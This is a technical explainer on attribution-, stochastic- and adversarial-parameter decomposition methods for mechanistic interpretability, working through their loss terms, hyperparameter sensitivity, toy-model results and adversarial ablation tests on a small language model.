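$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}} = \Big\|\theta^* - \sum_c P_c\Big\|_2^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{min}} = D\Big(f(x \mid \theta^*),\; f\big(x \mid \textstyle\sum_c s_c(x) P_c\big)\Big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{simp}} = \sum_c s_c(x) \sum_{l,m} |\sigma_{c,l,m}|^p .$$

Here $f(x \mid \theta)$ is the network's output with weights $\theta$, and $D$ measures the difference between two outputs, for example by squared error. The singular values $\sigma_{c,l,m}$ of component $c$ in layer $l$ measure how strongly its matrix acts along each of its independent directions, and the number of nonzero singular values is the matrix's rank. With $p$ at or just below 1, the simplicity loss is a smoother substitute for the total rank, much as L1 is for L0 in an SAE.

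Each training step runs the network twice. The first forward pass uses the original weights, and the backward pass after it gives the gradient of every output with respect to every weight. From these gradients APD computes an attribution for each component,

$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\big(\nabla_\theta f_o(x \mid \theta^*)\cdot P_c\big)^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of outputs. This is a first-order estimate of how much the outputs would change without the component. APD then keeps the $k$ components with the largest attributions and runs the network on their sum alone. The second backward pass trains those components to reproduce the original output. As Lee Sharkey, one of APD's designers, explained to Filan (2025), in *41*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, this update should give the chosen components larger attributions on similar inputs later.

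Despite its name, the minimality loss is a reconstruction error. The number of active components stays small because the researcher fixes $k$, as in a TopK SAE. Braun and colleagues share the count across a batch, as BatchTopK does, so $k$ is an average per input and needn't be a whole number. In their smallest experiment $k$ was 0.211, so each batch of 2,048 inputs had 432 active components in total.

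### What each term rules out

Suppose one component equals $\theta^*$ and all the others are zero. The components then sum exactly to $\theta^*$, and one component reproduces the output on every input, so the faithfulness and minimality losses are both zero. Only the simplicity loss is high, because the single component has the full rank of every matrix in the network.

Splitting a component into its singular directions doesn't lower the simplicity loss if all the pieces stay active, because their singular values add up to the same total as before. The loss falls only if some pieces can stay off on some inputs. The simplicity loss therefore depends on which components are selected, and on the minimality loss to test whether those components are enough.

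Without the minimality loss, 50 components could each hold one fiftieth of every weight. They would sum to the original exactly. At $p = 0.9$, one active component would have a simplicity loss about 34 times lower than the whole network's, because the loss depends on the size of the singular values as well as their number. But a network with one fiftieth of its weights gives a very different output, so the minimality loss would be high. (This example is an illustration, with the number of components and $p$ taken from one of APD's experiments.)

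Braun and colleagues argue for faithfulness using the example of a layer that computes a linear map in $d$ dimensions. A transcoder can always lower its losses on such a layer by adding latents that fire more rarely and cover narrower ranges of input. They argue that APD can't do this because the extra components would no longer sum to the layer's weights. APD's losses are lowest with a single $d$-dimensional component.

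A two-dimensional example, not taken from the paper, illustrates the argument. Let the map be the identity, and take eight unit vectors $u_i$ evenly spaced around a circle. A transcoder could approximate the map with one latent per direction, firing only the one nearest to the input, and 16 directions would give a better approximation. As weight matrices, however, the eight pieces $u_i u_i^\top$ sum to four times the identity. Dividing each piece by four corrects the sum, but then a single piece returns at most a quarter of its input. The pieces therefore cannot be both faithful together and sufficient alone, whereas a single component that holds the whole identity meets both requirements.

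Faithfulness doesn't guarantee that the components resemble the network's own mechanisms. Braun and colleagues give a counterexample that starts from a large set of unrelated networks $P'_c$, each an expert on some of the tasks that the original can do. Every expert then receives an equal share of whatever is missing from the sum:

$$P_c = P'_c + \frac{1}{C}\Big(\theta^* - \sum_{c'} P'_{c'}\Big).$$

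The new components add up to $\theta^*$ exactly, and one of them is always enough to match the original's performance, but they may reveal nothing about how the original works. To exclude such cases, the paper requires that the output stay the same when inactive components are partly or fully removed, in any combination. This condition is much stronger than the one used to train APD, which tests only the sum of the top $k$ components. In several experiments, Braun and colleagues also matched some hidden activations, since a decomposition might otherwise produce the right output by a different computation.

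A single component that holds the whole network can be the correct decomposition. Filan gave the example of a car whose steering wheel and speedometer are both active whenever the car is on. The losses can't separate them, because neither is ever active without the other. Sharkey agreed that a decomposition needs data in which some parts are active without others, and thought it possible that all the mechanisms of a network trained on group multiplication are active on every input, in which case APD would correctly return the original network. So when APD returns one component, either the simplicity weight is too low or the network has no separable parts on that data, and the losses alone can't always distinguish these explanations.

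### How the simplicity weight decides what counts as one mechanism

Braun and colleagues derive the minimality and simplicity terms from one quantity, the number of bits it takes to describe which components are active on an input and how strongly. Naming one of $C$ components takes $\log_2 C$ bits. If stating the attribution of each rank-one piece takes another $\alpha$ bits, the total is

$$\log_2 C \times (\text{active components}) + \alpha \times (\text{total rank of active components}).$$

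Describing two active rank-one pieces takes $2\log_2 C + 2\alpha$ bits if they are separate components but only $\log_2 C + 2\alpha$ if they are merged, because only one component has to be identified. On inputs that need only one of the pieces, however, merging adds $\alpha$ bits because the merged component includes both.

The point at which merging pays follows from the formula (the paper describes the effect but doesn't derive this condition). Let both pieces be needed on a share $q$ of inputs, and exactly one of them on a share $u$. Merging saves $q\log_2 C$ bits on average and costs $\alpha u$, so it shortens the description if

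$$u < \frac{q \log_2 C}{\alpha}.$$

With 128 components, naming one takes 7 bits. Suppose two pieces are both needed on 10% of inputs. At $\alpha = 7$, they merge if fewer than 10% of inputs need just one of them, and at $\alpha = 28$ the limit is 2.5%. At $\alpha = 0$ everything merges into the original network, and at very large $\alpha$ only pieces that are almost never needed separately merge. Changing $\alpha$ therefore changes what the method treats as a single mechanism, and no value is correct for every purpose. Braun and colleagues call it the resolution of the decomposition.

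The derivation assumes that each rank-one piece needs its own attribution. If one number per component were enough, rank would not appear in the formula, and the simplicity term would need a separate justification. The principle also doesn't determine how to weight the loss terms in practice. Sharkey told Filan that one has to fix some quantities, such as the acceptable error, before asking how short the description can be. He expected this to give a Pareto front rather than a single best decomposition.

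### Why APD's components come out too small

The simplest test of APD uses the toy model of superposition, a network that computes $\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$. The network has to reproduce its input after compressing it into a hidden layer with fewer dimensions than the input has features. This is possible because few features are present at a time. When only feature $c$ is present, the network needs only column $c$ of $W$, so the right components are matrices with one column of $W$ each and zeros elsewhere. A singular value decomposition can't find them because it gives at most as many components as the hidden layer has dimensions.

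APD found components that pointed in almost exactly the right directions. With five features in two dimensions, the average cosine similarity between a column and its best match was 0.998, and with 40 features in ten dimensions it was 0.996. However, the matching columns were too short, at 0.893 and 0.935 of the correct length respectively.

The simplicity loss can explain this, because it penalises the size of singular values as well as their number. Scaling a matrix down lowers the loss without changing the matrix's rank. The components still summed to $W$ in these experiments, so the missing length was in other components.

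A one-number example shows how both can be true (it simplifies APD's losses and isn't in the paper). Suppose a column has length 1 and the active component holds a length $a$ of it, while components that top-$k$ has left out on this input hold the rest. The sum is then exact for every $a$, so the faithfulness loss is zero. If the output error is $(1-a)^2$ and $p = 1$, the other two terms are

$$\beta(1-a)^2 + \alpha a,$$

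which is lowest at $a = 1 - \alpha/(2\beta)$. This is soft thresholding again. A simplicity weight one fifth as large as the minimality weight leaves the active component 10% too short.

Braun and colleagues suspected a trade-off between reconstruction and simplicity. Bushnaq and colleagues saw the conflict as one between simplicity and faithfulness, because if the correctly oriented components shrink, they no longer sum to the original weights, and other components have to make up the difference. The example fits both accounts. Shrinkage then not only makes components too small but also leaves small pieces of one mechanism in the components for others.

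### The sensitivity to $k$

A second toy model computes $y_i = x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of 100 inputs using only 50 neurons. Each input is nonzero 1% of the time, so on average one is active. Several neurons help compute each function, and APD's task is to find one component per function.

When $k$ is set to 1, the average number of active inputs per example, a batch of 256 may use 256 components. The number of active inputs in such a batch averages 256 with a standard deviation of about 16, so roughly half of all batches have more active inputs than components they may use. Braun and colleagues found that at $k = 1$, more components each computed two complete functions. Components like these let such batches still reproduce the output, but they are less simple.

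They therefore used $k = 1.28$, which allows about 328 components in a batch of that size and is almost always enough. The spare places caused a different problem. APD spread some functions over several components, and when they allowed only one component per input, the error became large for some functions. In a two-layer version, restricting each component to rank one in every layer nearly removed both problems.

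Knowing the true number of active features isn't enough to choose a $k$ that will work. The table lists the settings Braun and colleagues used and the average number of features active in the data. The hand-coded model sums four trigonometric functions, and a separate input bit switches each one on or off.

| Toy model | Faithfulness weight | Minimality weight | Simplicity weight | $k$ | Active features |
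|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition, 5 features | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.211 | 0.25 |
| Superposition, 40 features | 1 | 10 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 functions, one layer | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1.28 | 1 |
| 100 functions, two layers | 1 | 2 | 7 | 1.28 | 1 |
| Hand-coded functions | 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 0.2217 | 0.2 |

The chosen $k$ ranges from half the average to 28% above it. The simplicity weight ranges from 0.7 to 10 times the minimality weight. Some of this variation is accidental, since the researchers didn't test every setting systematically, but they report that the loss weights strongly affected the outcome and that $k$ had a smaller effect. Learning rate schedules, batch size and $p$ mattered less. On the hand-coded model, small changes to the settings gave very different results, and the researchers picked the decomposition in the paper from many runs.

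Sharkey said they chose $k$ by searching for values that recovered the known mechanisms. This works in a toy model but can't be done when the mechanisms are unknown. In that case, a wrong $k$ could produce plausible components with no sign that they are wrong.

### SPD replaces two of the choices

SPD needs no simplicity loss because its subcomponents are rank one by construction. A clustering step after training determines which subcomponents belong together. In the SPD experiments, the researchers already knew the right groups. For VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues added an explicit clustering method, but they rarely needed it.

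SPD also replaces top-$k$ with the causal importance $g$. Each subcomponent has its own small network to predict $g$, which takes in only the strength of the layer's input along the direction that the subcomponent reads. The mask on subcomponent $c$ is

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad r_c \sim U(0,1),$$

which makes it uniform between $g_c$ and 1. One random draw per training step was enough in the experiments. Writing $W$ for the original weights and $W'$ for the masked sum of subcomponents, the loss is

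$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}} + \beta_1\, D\big(f(x \mid W'),\, f(x \mid W)\big) + \beta_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{layer}} + \beta_3 \sum_c |g_c|^p .$$

The faithfulness loss is the same as in APD, except that it is divided by the number of weights. The third term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{layer}}$, measures the same output error as the second, but with only one matrix masked at a time and the original weights used elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues added it because masking all the matrices at once gives noisy gradients.

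If the masked reconstruction errors were the only terms besides faithfulness, $g = 1$ everywhere would be a perfect solution, because every mask would be exactly 1 and the subcomponents would sum to the original network. The importance term alone is minimized by $g = 0$ everywhere, whatever the subcomponents are. Masks would then vary freely between 0 and 1 on every input, and the output of a working network would change at random. The reconstruction and importance terms each have to exclude the other's trivial solution, as reconstruction and sparsity do in an SAE.

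Faithfulness plays a smaller role in SPD than in APD. SPD's random masks include values close to 1 for every subcomponent, so the reconstruction error already requires the full sum to behave like the original. Faithfulness also favours the original weights over others that behave alike. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), which applies SPD, says that this limits how far the decomposition can learn an alternative factorisation. It says the layerwise term has a similar effect, since each decomposed matrix must work when put back into the original model. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the layerwise term to leave the best solution almost unchanged, but their argument assumes that the subcomponents sum to the original weights, so the term is redundant only if faithfulness holds.

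Random masks also detect subcomponents that cancel each other, the case described in the first section. If two subcomponents contribute $+s$ and $-s$ to an output, independent masks $m_1$ and $m_2$ between 0 and 1 give an error of $s(m_1 - m_2)$, whose average square is $s^2/6$. The reconstruction term therefore raises $g$ for both. But random masks rarely produce the most damaging combinations of many subcomponents, which VPD searches for directly.

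### One subcomponent worked by hand

The effect of the minimality weight is easiest to see with a single subcomponent. This calculation is an illustration and doesn't appear in the SPD paper. Suppose the subcomponent adds $s$ to an output on some input, its size is fixed by faithfulness, and the reconstruction weight is 1. With mask $m$, the output is short by $s(1-m)$. Since $1-m$ is uniform between 0 and $1-g$, its average square is $(1-g)^2/3$. Writing $\beta$ for the minimality weight and taking $p = 1$, the loss is

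$$\frac{s^2(1-g)^2}{3} + \beta g .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$g = 1 - \frac{3\beta}{2s^2},$$

which reaches zero at $\beta = 2s^2/3$ and stays there for larger weights. For $s = 1$, $g$ is 0.985 at $\beta = 0.01$, 0.85 at 0.1, 0.25 at 0.5, and 0 from about 0.67 upwards.

The importance therefore shrinks as an SAE activation does under an L1 penalty, but the shrinkage does less harm. An SAE that lowers an activation by 5% reconstructs the input with a weaker signal, whereas an importance of 0.95 only lets the mask go as low as 0.95 and leaves the subcomponent's weights the same size. Bushnaq and colleagues say this is why SPD avoids APD's shrinkage.

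Without faithfulness, the subcomponent would grow slightly to offset its masks, which average less than 1. At $g = 0.95$, the reconstruction error would be lowest at a size about 2.5% above $s$. In a two-layer toy model, Bushnaq and colleagues found that SPD's subcomponents tended to contribute slightly more than the corresponding parts of the original network. They don't know why, but suggest that the settings may have been poor. The masks could also be the cause.

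The exponent $p$ affects how the importance responds to the weight. With $p = 2$, which SPD used in most of its experiments, the solution is

$$g = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + 3\beta},$$

which falls steadily but never reaches zero unless $s$ is zero. With $p$ below 1, an importance that has reached zero can get stuck there, like the feature in the earlier four-layer example of hysteresis.

Researchers normally avoid $p$ above 1 in SAEs because it rewards spreading activation across latents. With $p = 2$, one latent with activation 1 adds 1 to the penalty, but two with activation 0.5 add only 0.5 in total. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that SPD doesn't have this problem, because importance measures whether a subcomponent is needed, not how large it is. If a needed subcomponent splits in two, both halves are still needed, so each has an importance near 1 and the penalty doubles.

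The one-subcomponent example supports this argument within limits. With $s = 1$, $p = 2$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the lowest loss is 0.0097 for the whole subcomponent and 0.0187 for two independently masked halves. Splitting gives a lower loss only above $\beta \approx 1.17$. At that point the single subcomponent's importance has fallen to 0.22, which already violates the argument's assumption that needed pieces have an importance near 1.

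### Weights that are too low, right and too high

Bushnaq and colleagues state three ideal conditions under which any positive minimality weight would be enough: no noise from training on batches, unlimited numerical precision, and inactive mechanisms that have no effect on the output. Under these conditions, an unneeded subcomponent has $s = 0$, so its importance doesn't affect reconstruction and even the smallest penalty reduces that importance to zero. Minimality then only selects among solutions that reconstruct equally well, as in the lexicographic limit.

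The third condition fails in a network with superposition, because inactive mechanisms overlap slightly with active ones and add small errors to the output. In the example with $p = 1$, suppose a needed subcomponent has an effect of 1 and an unneeded one has an effect of 0.01. The unneeded subcomponent's importance reaches zero only if $\beta$ is above about 0.00007, and the needed one's importance stays at 0.95 or more only if $\beta$ is below about 0.033. The upper limit is about 500 times the lower, so a wide range of $\beta$ satisfies both. If the unneeded subcomponent's effect is 0.1, the lower limit rises to about 0.007, and the upper limit is only about five times as high.

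| Effect of the unneeded subcomponent | Its $g$ reaches 0 above | Needed $g$ stays at 0.95 or more below | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any positive $\beta$ | 0.033 | no lower limit |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 0.033 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.033 | 5 |

The limits depend on the square of each effect, so a modest increase in interference narrows the useful range a lot. A needed subcomponent with a weak effect narrows it from the other end.

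Bushnaq and colleagues tested five minimality weights on the one-layer model that computes 100 functions. They gave the model one active input at a time and checked which subcomponents had high importance. The model's input matrix should split into 100 subcomponents, one for each function, and its output matrix into 50 subcomponents that are always active together and form a single mechanism of rank 50.

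| Minimality weight | Input matrix | Output matrix | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | Several subcomponents important for one input | Not described | Not described |
| Right | One subcomponent per input | 50 subcomponents, active together | Close to the original |
| Too high | Importances fall far below 1 | About one subcomponent per input, many with small importances for others | High error |

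The fall in importances at high minimality weights matches the calculation for a single subcomponent. The output matrix changes differently, with the number of subcomponents rising from 50 to about 100 as the minimality weight increases. This can lower the loss. At $p = 2$, 50 subcomponents with an importance near 1 add a penalty of about 50 on every input, while one with an importance near 1 and 99 with an importance of 0.1 add about 2. Once the minimality weight is large enough, that reduction can outweigh a considerable reconstruction error.

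The penalty weight changes the kind of decomposition SPD finds. At the right weight, the output matrix appears as one shared step that every input uses, and at a high weight it appears as many separate steps. APD had also split the matrix in the same model, which Bushnaq and colleagues think was a mistake caused by a poorly chosen $k$. One function is active per input on average, so a shared output component would have to be a second active component on each input, and $k = 1.28$ was too low to allow that. Too low a $k$ in APD and too high a penalty in SPD can thus lead to the same mistake. The results at the five weights don't show whether the split happens suddenly or gradually.

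### How well the two methods recover known mechanisms

For the superposition model, both papers report the average cosine similarity between each true column and its best match, and the ratio of their lengths. The "hidden identity" versions insert an identity matrix in the middle of the network, which tests the linear-map argument.

| Model | APD cosine | APD length ratio | SPD cosine | SPD length ratio |
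|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 features, hidden identity | not recovered | not recovered | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 features, hidden identity | not recovered | not recovered | 1.000 | 1.031 |

APD's columns are about 7–11% too short. SPD's are within about 1% of the right length in three cases and 3% too long in the fourth. Cosine similarity can't detect surplus pieces, because it is measured only for the best match to each column. In the five-feature runs, though, SPD's 15 surplus subcomponents, out of 20, had almost no weight.

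The hidden identity matrix is the better test of faithfulness. In the five-feature model, it acts on two dimensions, and SPD split it into two subcomponents, although 20 were available. In the 40-feature model, it acts on ten dimensions, and SPD split it into ten. A transcoder on the same layer could have kept adding latents. The SPD results support the argument that requiring subcomponents to sum to the original weights prevents endless splitting, at least for a small linear layer.

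SPD also recovered mechanisms spread over two and three layers, while APD struggled with more than two. These results depended on the random seed, which Bushnaq and colleagues attributed to unlucky starting points.

They offer several reasons for SPD's greater reliability besides its lack of a simplicity loss. APD trains only the top $k$ components on each input, so many components die. To allow for this, Braun and colleagues started with 130 components for the 100 functions, and with 200 in the two-layer version. In SPD, even a subcomponent with $g = 0$ nearly always has a mask above zero, so it still receives a gradient. SPD also tests removal directly, whereas APD uses gradient attributions, which can miss a component if small changes to the original weights have little effect but removing the component has a large one. Sharkey's example is an attention layer that already attends almost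 entirely to one position. A small change to its weights has little effect, but a large one can redirect its attention.

Bushnaq and colleagues call the minimality weight a much more forgiving setting than $k$. This may be true within one model, but the weight had to change between models. They used $3\times10^{-3}$ for five features in two dimensions, $10^{-4}$ for 40 features in ten, $10^{-5}$ for the one- and two-layer function models, and $5\times10^{-6}$ for three layers. These values span a 600-fold range, although the first was used with $p = 1$ and the others with $p = 2$. A weight that works on one network is therefore a poor guess for another, and when a network's mechanisms are unknown, there is no recovery score to use in correcting the guess.

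## Reconstruction under worst-case ablation in a language model

The random masks that Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in SPD test only the average case, and the average error can be low even if a few combinations of removals ruin the output. Adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues published in May 2026, adds a second optimiser that searches for the most damaging combination. The minimality term depends on reconstruction, so if the reconstruction error is low only on average, parts that the network needs can be marked as unimportant.

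### How an average can hide a failure

The two halves of the cancelling pair from the previous section contribute $+s$ and $-s$ to an output, so removing both causes no error. If an objective tests only joint removal, minimality can therefore push both importances to zero. Under random masks the average squared error is $s^2/6$, but it rises to $s^2$ in the worst case, when only one half is removed.

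The gap between the average error under random masks and the worst-case error grows with the number of subcomponents. Suppose $n$ subcomponents have importance zero, half contributing $+s$ and half $-s$ (this example isn't from the VPD paper). Independent random masks give an average squared error of $ns^2/12$. An adversary that keeps the positive subcomponents and removes the negative ones produces a squared error of $n^2s^2/4$, which is $3n$ times the average. With 1,000 subcomponents and $s = 0.01$, the average is about 0.008 and the adversary's error is 25.

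If each subcomponent with importance 1 adds $\beta$ to the loss, keeping all 1,000 adds $1{,}000\beta$. If random masks are used to measure the error, dropping all 1,000 gives a lower loss than keeping them once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.000008. If the adversary is used instead, $\beta$ must exceed 0.025. Between those two values, keeping the subcomponents gives the lower loss only when the adversary is used.

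Random masks also almost never come close to removing all the unimportant subcomponents at once. In the language model that VPD decomposed, about 9,800 subcomponents are used somewhere in the data but are unimportant at a typical token position. The average of 9,800 independent random factors between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.003, so it is almost always within 0.01 of one half. Random masks therefore test the network with its unimportant subcomponents at about half strength on average, and a low error in that test is weak evidence that the error would stay low if they were removed completely.

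### The five terms

VPD minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} + \beta_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}} + \beta_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} + \beta_5\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}.$$

Both reconstruction terms use SPD's mask, $m = g + (1-g)r$, and differ only in how $r$ is chosen. They measure the error as a KL divergence, which is zero when the masked network gives each possible next token the same probability as the original network does. Bushnaq and colleagues used the loss weights below on the language model. These weights aren't comparable with one another because the terms have very different scales.

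| Term | Weight | What it measures | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | 0.5 | Error with the most damaging $r$ found | Keeps parts that matter only in some combinations |
| Random-mask reconstruction | 0.5 | Error with random $r$ | Stops early training from stalling and protects average quality |
| Importance minimality | $2\times10^{-4}$ | Sum of the importances, each raised to a power $p$ | Few subcomponents needed on each input |
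| Frequency minimality | $1\times10^{-4}$ | The same sum, with a higher rate for subcomponents used often | Separates circuits that share a subcomponent |
| $\Delta$ penalty | $10^7$ | Mean squared size of the remainder | Keeps computation out of the remainder |

At each position, both reconstruction terms mask a random selection of the model's 24 matrices and leave the others intact. The selection can range from a single matrix to all 24, so VPD doesn't need SPD's separate layerwise term.

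### An exact sum and what gives it meaning

The extra component that VPD adds for each weight matrix $W$, called the $\Delta$-component, is

$$\Delta = W - \sum_c u_c v_c^\top .$$

The sum is then exact by construction, even if every subcomponent is zero, in which case $\Delta$ equals $W$. Parameter faithfulness in this form therefore doesn't constrain the subcomponents on its own.

VPD fixes the causal importance of $\Delta$ at zero, so the masks can remove $\Delta$ partly or fully, and the output must still match the original model's closely. If all the subcomponents were zero, removing $\Delta$ would leave a zero matrix and a very high reconstruction error.

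Bushnaq and colleagues also penalise the size of $\Delta$ directly. The two reconstruction terms would force $\Delta$ to be harmless if they reached zero, but in practice they never do. Because $\Delta$ can have any rank, it could also perform more complicated computations than a subcomponent can.

### A persistent adversary

The adversary uses gradient ascent. It computes how the reconstruction error changes with each factor $r$, moves every factor in the direction that raises the error, and clips the results to between 0 and 1. A good attack needs many such steps, and each requires a forward and backward pass through the network, so starting from scratch on every batch would take too much compute.

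VPD therefore keeps the factors from one batch to the next and updates them three times per training step. Each of the 64 sequences in a batch has 512 positions, and each position has its own factor for every subcomponent, for a total of about 1.3 billion factors. The next batch has different text at the same positions, so a set of factors keeps harming reconstruction only if it does so on more than one piece of text.

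Bushnaq and colleagues note that the persistent adversary might get stuck at a local maximum during training. Like the average it replaces, it could then make the error look low even though worse combinations existed. For evaluation, they start a new adversary on each batch and give it more steps. At the end of training, the divergence was 0.24 with random masks, 0.57 with the persistent adversary, and 0.83 with a new adversary after 20 steps. Part of the difference between the two adversaries may come from the training procedure, which masks only some of the matrices at a time.

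### Separating circuits that share a subcomponent

Suppose circuit A reads direction $v_A$, circuit B reads $v_B$, and both write to $u$. Their weight matrices sum to $u(v_A + v_B)^\top$, which still has rank one, so a single subcomponent can contain both circuits.

The importance minimality loss does not favor splitting circuits A and B into separate subcomponents. If A is needed at 100 positions in a batch and B at 100 others, a merged subcomponent is important at 200 positions and two separate ones are important at 100 each, so the total is 200 either way. If both circuits are ever needed at the same position, merging them lowers the total.

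A theoretical construction in the VPD paper gives an extreme example. It packs 64 rank-one circuits into layers 21 neurons wide, with only one circuit active at a time. The circuits form eight groups, and within each group they share exactly the same input or output neurons. Each group therefore sums to one rank-one matrix, and importance minimality is no lower for 64 subcomponents than for eight. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in real decompositions, where some subcomponents took part in two unrelated computations, one when the input pointed along the direction they read and the other when it pointed the opposite way.

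The frequency term makes each use of a subcomponent more expensive if the subcomponent is used often. Let $s_c = \sum |g_c|^p$ over all $N$ positions in the batch, which is roughly the number of positions where subcomponent $c$ is important. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}} = \frac1N\sum_c s_c, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} = \frac1N\sum_c s_c\log_2(1+s_c).$$

In the example, the merged subcomponent contributes $200\log_2 201 \approx 1{,}530$ to the second sum, while the two separate ones contribute $2\times100\log_2 101 \approx 1{,}332$ in total, so separating the circuits now lowers the loss.

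The paper doesn't calculate when A and B stay separate, but the same formulas can be used to do so. When the frequency weight is half the importance weight, as in VPD, keeping them separate gives the lower loss if they coincide at fewer than about 18 of their 100 positions. Without the frequency term, merging them would give the lower loss if they shared even one position. The frequency weight therefore helps determine what counts as one mechanism, as the simplicity weight does in APD.

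Increasing the batch size also increases the pressure towards sparsity, even if no other setting changes. Doubling the batch roughly doubles every $s_c$, which adds about 1 to the logarithm for any subcomponent used more than a few times. At VPD's settings, this has the same effect as raising the importance weight from $2\times10^{-4}$ to $3\times10^{-4}$.

Bushnaq and colleagues chose the logarithm mostly by trial and error, but also give a reason for it. A rounding error in a subcomponent's weights affects the output every time the network uses that subcomponent. To keep the total error constant, a subcomponent used more often has to be stored more precisely, and the extra bits this takes grow with the logarithm of the number of uses.

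On its own, a penalty on frequent use would also favour splitting a general mechanism into many specialised copies. Suppose a mechanism $M$ is needed on every input. A false decomposition could contain ten full copies of $M$, each marked as important on a different tenth of the inputs, and a remainder of $-9M$ that is never marked as important. These parts sum to $M$. On any input, removing all the unimportant parts together leaves exactly one copy, so this test does not detect the false decomposition.

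Partial removal exposes the problem. Under random masks, the mechanism's strength averages 1, but its standard deviation is about 2.7, and an adversary can move it anywhere from $-8$ to 10. The example is a small version of a lookup table the VPD paper describes, in which every training input has its own made-up component. Random masks are enough to rule out a case this crude.

In practice, VPD split few of its subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues compared two runs, one with eight times as many subcomponents as the other. Only 2.7% of the live subcomponents in the smaller run had more than one close match in the larger run.

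### Results on the language model

The 24 matrices contain about 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters. Most of the rest are in the token embeddings, which VPD did not decompose. Training began with 38,912 subcomponents. The table shows how many were still live at the end, with an average importance above $10^{-6}$, and how many had an importance above zero at each token position, on average.

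| Layer | Live subcomponents | Active per position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 9,972 | 205.0 |

Each matrix has a rank of up to 768, so their ranks total up to 18,432. If the matrices have full rank, the 9,972 live subcomponents, each of rank one, can't add up to them, and the other subcomponents and $\Delta$ must make up the difference. A dead subcomponent thus differs from a dead latent in an SAE because it can have substantial weights that the decomposition treats as unnecessary on the data.

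Cross-entropy measures how well the network predicts text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct next token, so lower is better. The table below leaves out $\Delta$ in every row except the first. The last column gives the share of its original training compute that the target model needed to reach the same cross-entropy.

| Masks | Cross-entropy | Compute equivalent |
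|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Keep every subcomponent with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Keep only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The subcomponents come close to adding up to the original network, since using all of them raises the cross-entropy by only 0.01. Removing the unimportant ones raises it from 2.72 to 2.94, so they do have some effect. Random masks do better because they leave the unimportant parts at about half strength. The damage looks larger when measured in training compute, since a network reduced to its important subcomponents predicts text about as well as the original did after an eighth of its training.

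A better score in the lower rows would not necessarily mean a better decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues say they could easily get nearly perfect reconstruction with importances as masks by adding the reconstruction error from those masks to the training loss. The parts would then work together when everything else is absent, which is a much weaker property than being robust to any combination of removals.

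The attack results are considerably worse. Here the adversary used one factor per subcomponent, shared across a batch of 128 sequences of 512 tokens.

| Attack steps | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For scale, a network that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. At 160 steps, the attacked network's divergence is far higher, so it must give almost no probability to tokens that are likely under the original network. All of this damage comes from removing or weakening parts that the decomposition marks as unimportant. At 20 steps, the text that the attacked network generates is still partly coherent.

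### Training without the adversary

To find out what the adversarial term adds, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the main run without it and compared the two decompositions' cross-entropy at different values of $r$. The run with the adversary had much lower cross-entropy when $r$ was small. At $r = 0$ the masks equal the importances, so the unimportant parts are weakest there.

The result fits the calculation about random masks above. Training only on random factors leaves the unimportant parts at about half strength, so it does little to make reconstruction work without them. An adversary can lower many factors together and reach combinations that random draws almost never produce.

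However, part of the difference between the two runs could come from a change in the balance between reconstruction and minimality. The control omitted one term but otherwise had the same configuration, so it had half the total weight on reconstruction and the same weight on minimality. Doubling the weight on random-mask reconstruction in the control would separate the effect of this change from the effect of omitting the term.

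### Small explanations that fail under attack

The VPD paper's experiments on single prompts show more directly how optimizing for minimality can exploit a weak test. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues trained new importances for this one prediction to find the smallest set of subcomponents that produces it. One version only required the model to predict "her" with the importances as masks, while another required it to do so under random masks and a short attack.

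| Test used in training | Subcomponents kept | Probability of "her", importances as masks | Random masks | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importances as masks | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random masks and attack | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-part explanation consists of one pathway that carries gender information from "princess" and another that detects the verb and favours a pronoun. It looks excellent on the first two tests, and even predicts "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". But the adversary can set the other subcomponents so that the prediction vanishes. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the six parts push "her" up without suppressing pathways that predict other words. A version trained with random masks alone kept 14 subcomponents and also fell below 0.0005 under attack.

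When the test is easy, both sets give "her" a higher probability than the original model does. The researchers see this as another sign that a small explanation is unfaithful, because an accurate account of the model should also reproduce its uncertainty.

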